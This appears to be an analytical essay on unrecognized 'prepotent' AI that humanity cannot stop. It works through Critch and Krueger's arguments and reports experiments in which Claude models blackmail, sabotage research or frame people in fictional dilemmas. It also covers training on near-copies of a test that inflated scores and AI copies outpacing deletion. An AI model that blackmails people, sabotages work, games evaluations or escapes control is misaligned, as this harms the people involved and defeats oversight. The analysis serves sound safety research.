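If AI improves gradually, developers seem unlikely to go straight from a harmless system to an unstoppable one without noticing. They would first see systems that were somewhat difficult to stop, and people would learn from the accidents some of those systems caused. Some evidence supports this objection. METR and Anthropic both noticed that AI was speeding up research well before any system could do all of it alone, and Anthropic added new tests after its cybersecurity incidents. Gradual progress makes a complete surprise less likely, particularly with technological autonomy, where developers have strong commercial reasons to track what their systems can do.

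It is less reassuring about control. Suppose, in another invented example, that people can delete 10% of a system's copies every day. If the system makes new copies equal to 9% of the existing ones each day, it slowly dies out, but if it makes 11%, it grows. That improvement would look minor on a chart of capabilities. The system would not necessarily be prepotent at 11%, because it would take about ten weeks to double in number, and people could use that time to get better at deleting it. They would have less time if it replicated faster. A small change in ability can therefore make a large difference to whether people can stop a system, even when the technology changes gradually.

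Developers may also have less and less time to learn from warnings. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If models improve twice as fast, developers have half as long to investigate each accident before the next generation arrives. Obfuscation would remove some warnings, and other parts of prepotence may never produce a dramatic one. For example, society can gradually come to depend on a system, with each step looking much like the one before.

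Warnings might also change the type of disaster without preventing it. If a series of accidents makes developers seriously suspect that their next system will be prepotent, and they deploy it anyway, the disaster would no longer be Type 1b, but it could be just as deadly.

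## Would an unrecognized case probably be fatal?

If developers miss every warning and deploy a system that humanity cannot stop, people might still survive, because a prepotent technology need not be a lethal one. Critch and Krueger nevertheless think that survival would be in serious doubt. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The developers misjudged the system's capacity for impact.
2. They therefore did their safety work under false assumptions.
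3. Most ways of transforming the Earth would leave it unable to support human life.
4. Nobody can stop this transformation.
5. So the system is "relatively likely" to be an MPAI, meaning that it makes human survival impossible.

Critch stated the conclusion more strongly in his 2018 draft, the source of *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, where he called such a system "highly likely to be misaligned as well". The 2020 wording makes most sense as a comparison, because Critch and Krueger conclude that unrecognized prepotence brings "an increased likelihood of unrecognized misalignment", presumably relative to prepotent systems whose developers knew they were prepotent. That claim is much more modest. If developers who knew caused extinction 2% of the time and those who didn't know caused it 6% of the time, the comparison would be correct, but an unrecognized case would still probably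 not be fatal.

Failing to recognize prepotence clearly makes deployment more dangerous only if the team and the system are held fixed. A team that knows about the prepotence can do everything an ignorant team would do, and it can also plan for the loss of control or cancel the release. But most careful developers who knew would cancel, so the teams that knowingly release prepotent systems may mostly be overconfident or want a weapon, whereas a conscientious company could release such a system by mistake. Knowing deployments might therefore be deadlier on average, even though knowledge makes each team safer.

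### Would the safety work still hold?

Some safety measures work only if people can intervene. For example, a company's plan to release a model gradually, watch for trouble and withdraw the model if anything goes wrong will fail if the company can't withdraw it. Measures that shape what a system tries to do may still help. If training has made a model avoid harming people, it might continue to do so after it becomes powerful, even if its developers didn't foresee that power. The developers may also have made a smaller mistake than the argument suggests. They could foresee enormous effects, work hard to make them benign, and be wrong only in thinking that they could reverse them.

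Critch and Krueger answer that safety techniques that work on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones, and so create "a false sense of security". Whether they fail is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study a small version of it by testing whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a human faces a dilemma and the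 AI only gives advice worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior.

In the same research, training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have badly overestimated how well the training had worked.

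Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a little evidence. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but a larger model is not necessarily much more powerful, and nobody knows how a 4.7-fold increase in size compares with the gap between a model that people can stop and one that they can't.

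Less encouragingly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier. A method's success with one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it might appear. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make it harder to notice when training has failed to carry over.

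None of these experiments covers the situation that matters most here, in which an AI system could go rogue and succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls such contexts "dangerous inputs". The system has to behave well in them, but developers can't safely test whether it will. Developers who know that their system is prepotent can at least prepare for dangerous inputs. The false assumption that people could always stop the system seems to do the most harm here, because developers who hold it would see little reason to prepare. And if the system is more like a virus than an agent, and spreads without anything like motives, training it to have good motives won't help.

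### What companies have reason to fix

Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES, disagree about how far market incentives will solve alignment. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch argues that companies will have to solve the alignment of one system with one user, because if a powerful system doesn't do what anybody wants, "you can't ship a product". Krueger replied in an online comment that economic incentives would not solve the problem well enough or soon enough.

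If Critch is right, even a prepotent system that nobody recognized as such would be fairly well aligned with its users, because its developers would have needed that to sell it. The blackmail case gives some support to both authors. Anthropic worked hard on the problem and largely eliminated the behavior in its tests, as Critch would predict. But it had found the problem while the Claude 4 models were still in training, and it released them anyway. A company evidently can sell a model that behaves badly in rare situations and improve the next one. That is tolerable when people can correct or withdraw the model, but it would be disastrous if the model were prepotent.

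Customers also reward the behavior they can see, and no customer has seen how a system behaves once humanity can't stop it. Krueger's doubt therefore seems better founded for this risk. Critch's optimism wouldn't imply that humanity was safe, and he doesn't claim that it would. He compares the problem to pollution, since a car can take its driver where they want to go and still harm everyone else.

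### Human fragility

Critch and Krueger expect an unrecognized case to be fatal, for a reason they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and air that doesn't poison them, along with temperatures, pressures and radiation levels within narrow limits. Machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. A system that transforms the planet could therefore kill people in many ways without damaging itself, and a change that is harmless at first may become lethal if it continues for long enough. Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but they think extinction by some route is much more likely.

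How much the total risk of extinction exceeds the risk from any single route depends on whether the routes are independent. Suppose human survival requires twenty conditions, and the system has a 5% chance of violating each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if a single fact settles all twenty, such as whether the system protects the biosphere, the probability stays at 5%.

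Critch and Krueger then compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which humans most likely could not survive on. But people don't generate AI systems arbitrarily. They design them, train them largely on human writing and keep the versions that prove useful, and the systems start out on a planet that is already habitable. Even if most possible states of the Earth are deadly, that doesn't show how likely a product built for human customers is to bring one about.

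Critch and Krueger largely concede this. They say the risk depends on the distribution from which the system would be drawn, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. They also state the Human Fragility Argument for a system deployed "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity". The developers in a Type 1b case may well have made an effort, though a misinformed one. The argument applies to them at full strength only if misinformed effort does almost nothing to make a system safer, and the experiments on alignment training don't show that.

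Defenders of the argument can reply that developers select for usefulness over short periods and on a limited scale. A company will drop a system that visibly harms its customers, but it is much less likely to notice a side effect that takes thirty years or appears only when the system operates across the whole planet. Humanity has so far survived the nearest precedent, human industry, but the people who ran the factories needed the same air and water as everyone else and could change course when they saw the damage. The precedent is also subject to a selection effect, since nobody would be around to discuss a transformation that had killed everyone.

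Critch and Krueger decline to estimate the chance of survival. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that people should expect catastrophic failures if AI turns the world into a tightly coupled, complex system. They also cite research on organizations that have managed hazardous systems for decades without incident. But a prepotent system would have to be managed safely forever, because nobody could retire it. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% each year, humanity would have a 95% chance of avoiding one for fifty years, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a thousand.

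### Unstoppable but steerable

Humanity could survive a prepotent AI if people were able to redirect the impact that they couldn't stop. For example, if prepotent mining machines copied themselves faster than anyone could destroy them, but always headed for the richest ore, people might lure them away from farmland and water supplies, perhaps for long enough to work out a lasting arrangement.

Unstoppability, then, takes away the usual remedy for mistakes, though it doesn't make a transformation lethal. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by grounding models that had crashed. Steering an AI can partly substitute for stopping it, but a team that didn't recognize the prepotence is badly placed to steer. Developers who expected to be unable to stop the AI would probably have built and tested other ways to influence it, whereas this team would have to find them afterward, possibly in a hurry.

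The comparative claim is therefore convincing for any given team, because a team that doesn't know how powerful its system is will usually take fewer precautions than it would if it knew. But nobody has shown that an unrecognized case would probably end in extinction.

### Should anyone build prepotent AI?

Critch concludes from human fragility that people shouldn't make prepotent AI. In the interview he compares the conditions for human survival, such as the temperature and the composition of the atmosphere, to knobs that may end up "set wrong" if people can no longer turn them. He would not make an exception for a system meant to protect humanity from other AI, because if its builders got it wrong, nobody could correct the mistake. He and Krueger ask why people wouldn't instead build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

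A worldwide ban on prepotent AI would not have to be prepotent itself. A critic on an online forum argued that it would, and that a ban might therefore be self-defeating, but prepotence depends on what humans could do if they all agreed. Humanity could still repeal a ban run by governments and inspectors, even if no single country could escape it. The Montreal Protocol, which Critch and Krueger cite as a success of coordination, banned the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer without creating anything that humanity couldn't undo. Software is probably much harder to police than chemical plants, so the critic may be right that a ban would need very powerful enforcement. The ban would become prepotent only if people handed its enforcement to AI systems that they could not collectively switch off.

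The critic also suggested that an aligned prepotent system might be *safer* than a weaker one, because it would be harder to use as a weapon and because people would be less tempted to use it rashly if they could see that the consequences would be permanent. This may be true of a system that is aligned, but Critch is worried about getting the alignment wrong. The permanence would also deter people only if they knew the system was prepotent, and in an unrecognized case they don't.

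Critch's own argument is not decisive either. Suppose someone else is about to deploy a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to prevent this is to build a protective prepotent system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Refusing to build the protective system would then be more dangerous and just as irreversible. Critch's rule is sensible if people have other ways to prevent such a deployment, as he and Krueger hope, but we can't conclude that they do just because mistakes are permanent.

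A ban would also have to work on developers who believed they were obeying it. A team in a Type 1b case doesn't think it is building prepotent AI, so the ban would not change its behavior unless inspectors could recognize prepotence better than the team could.
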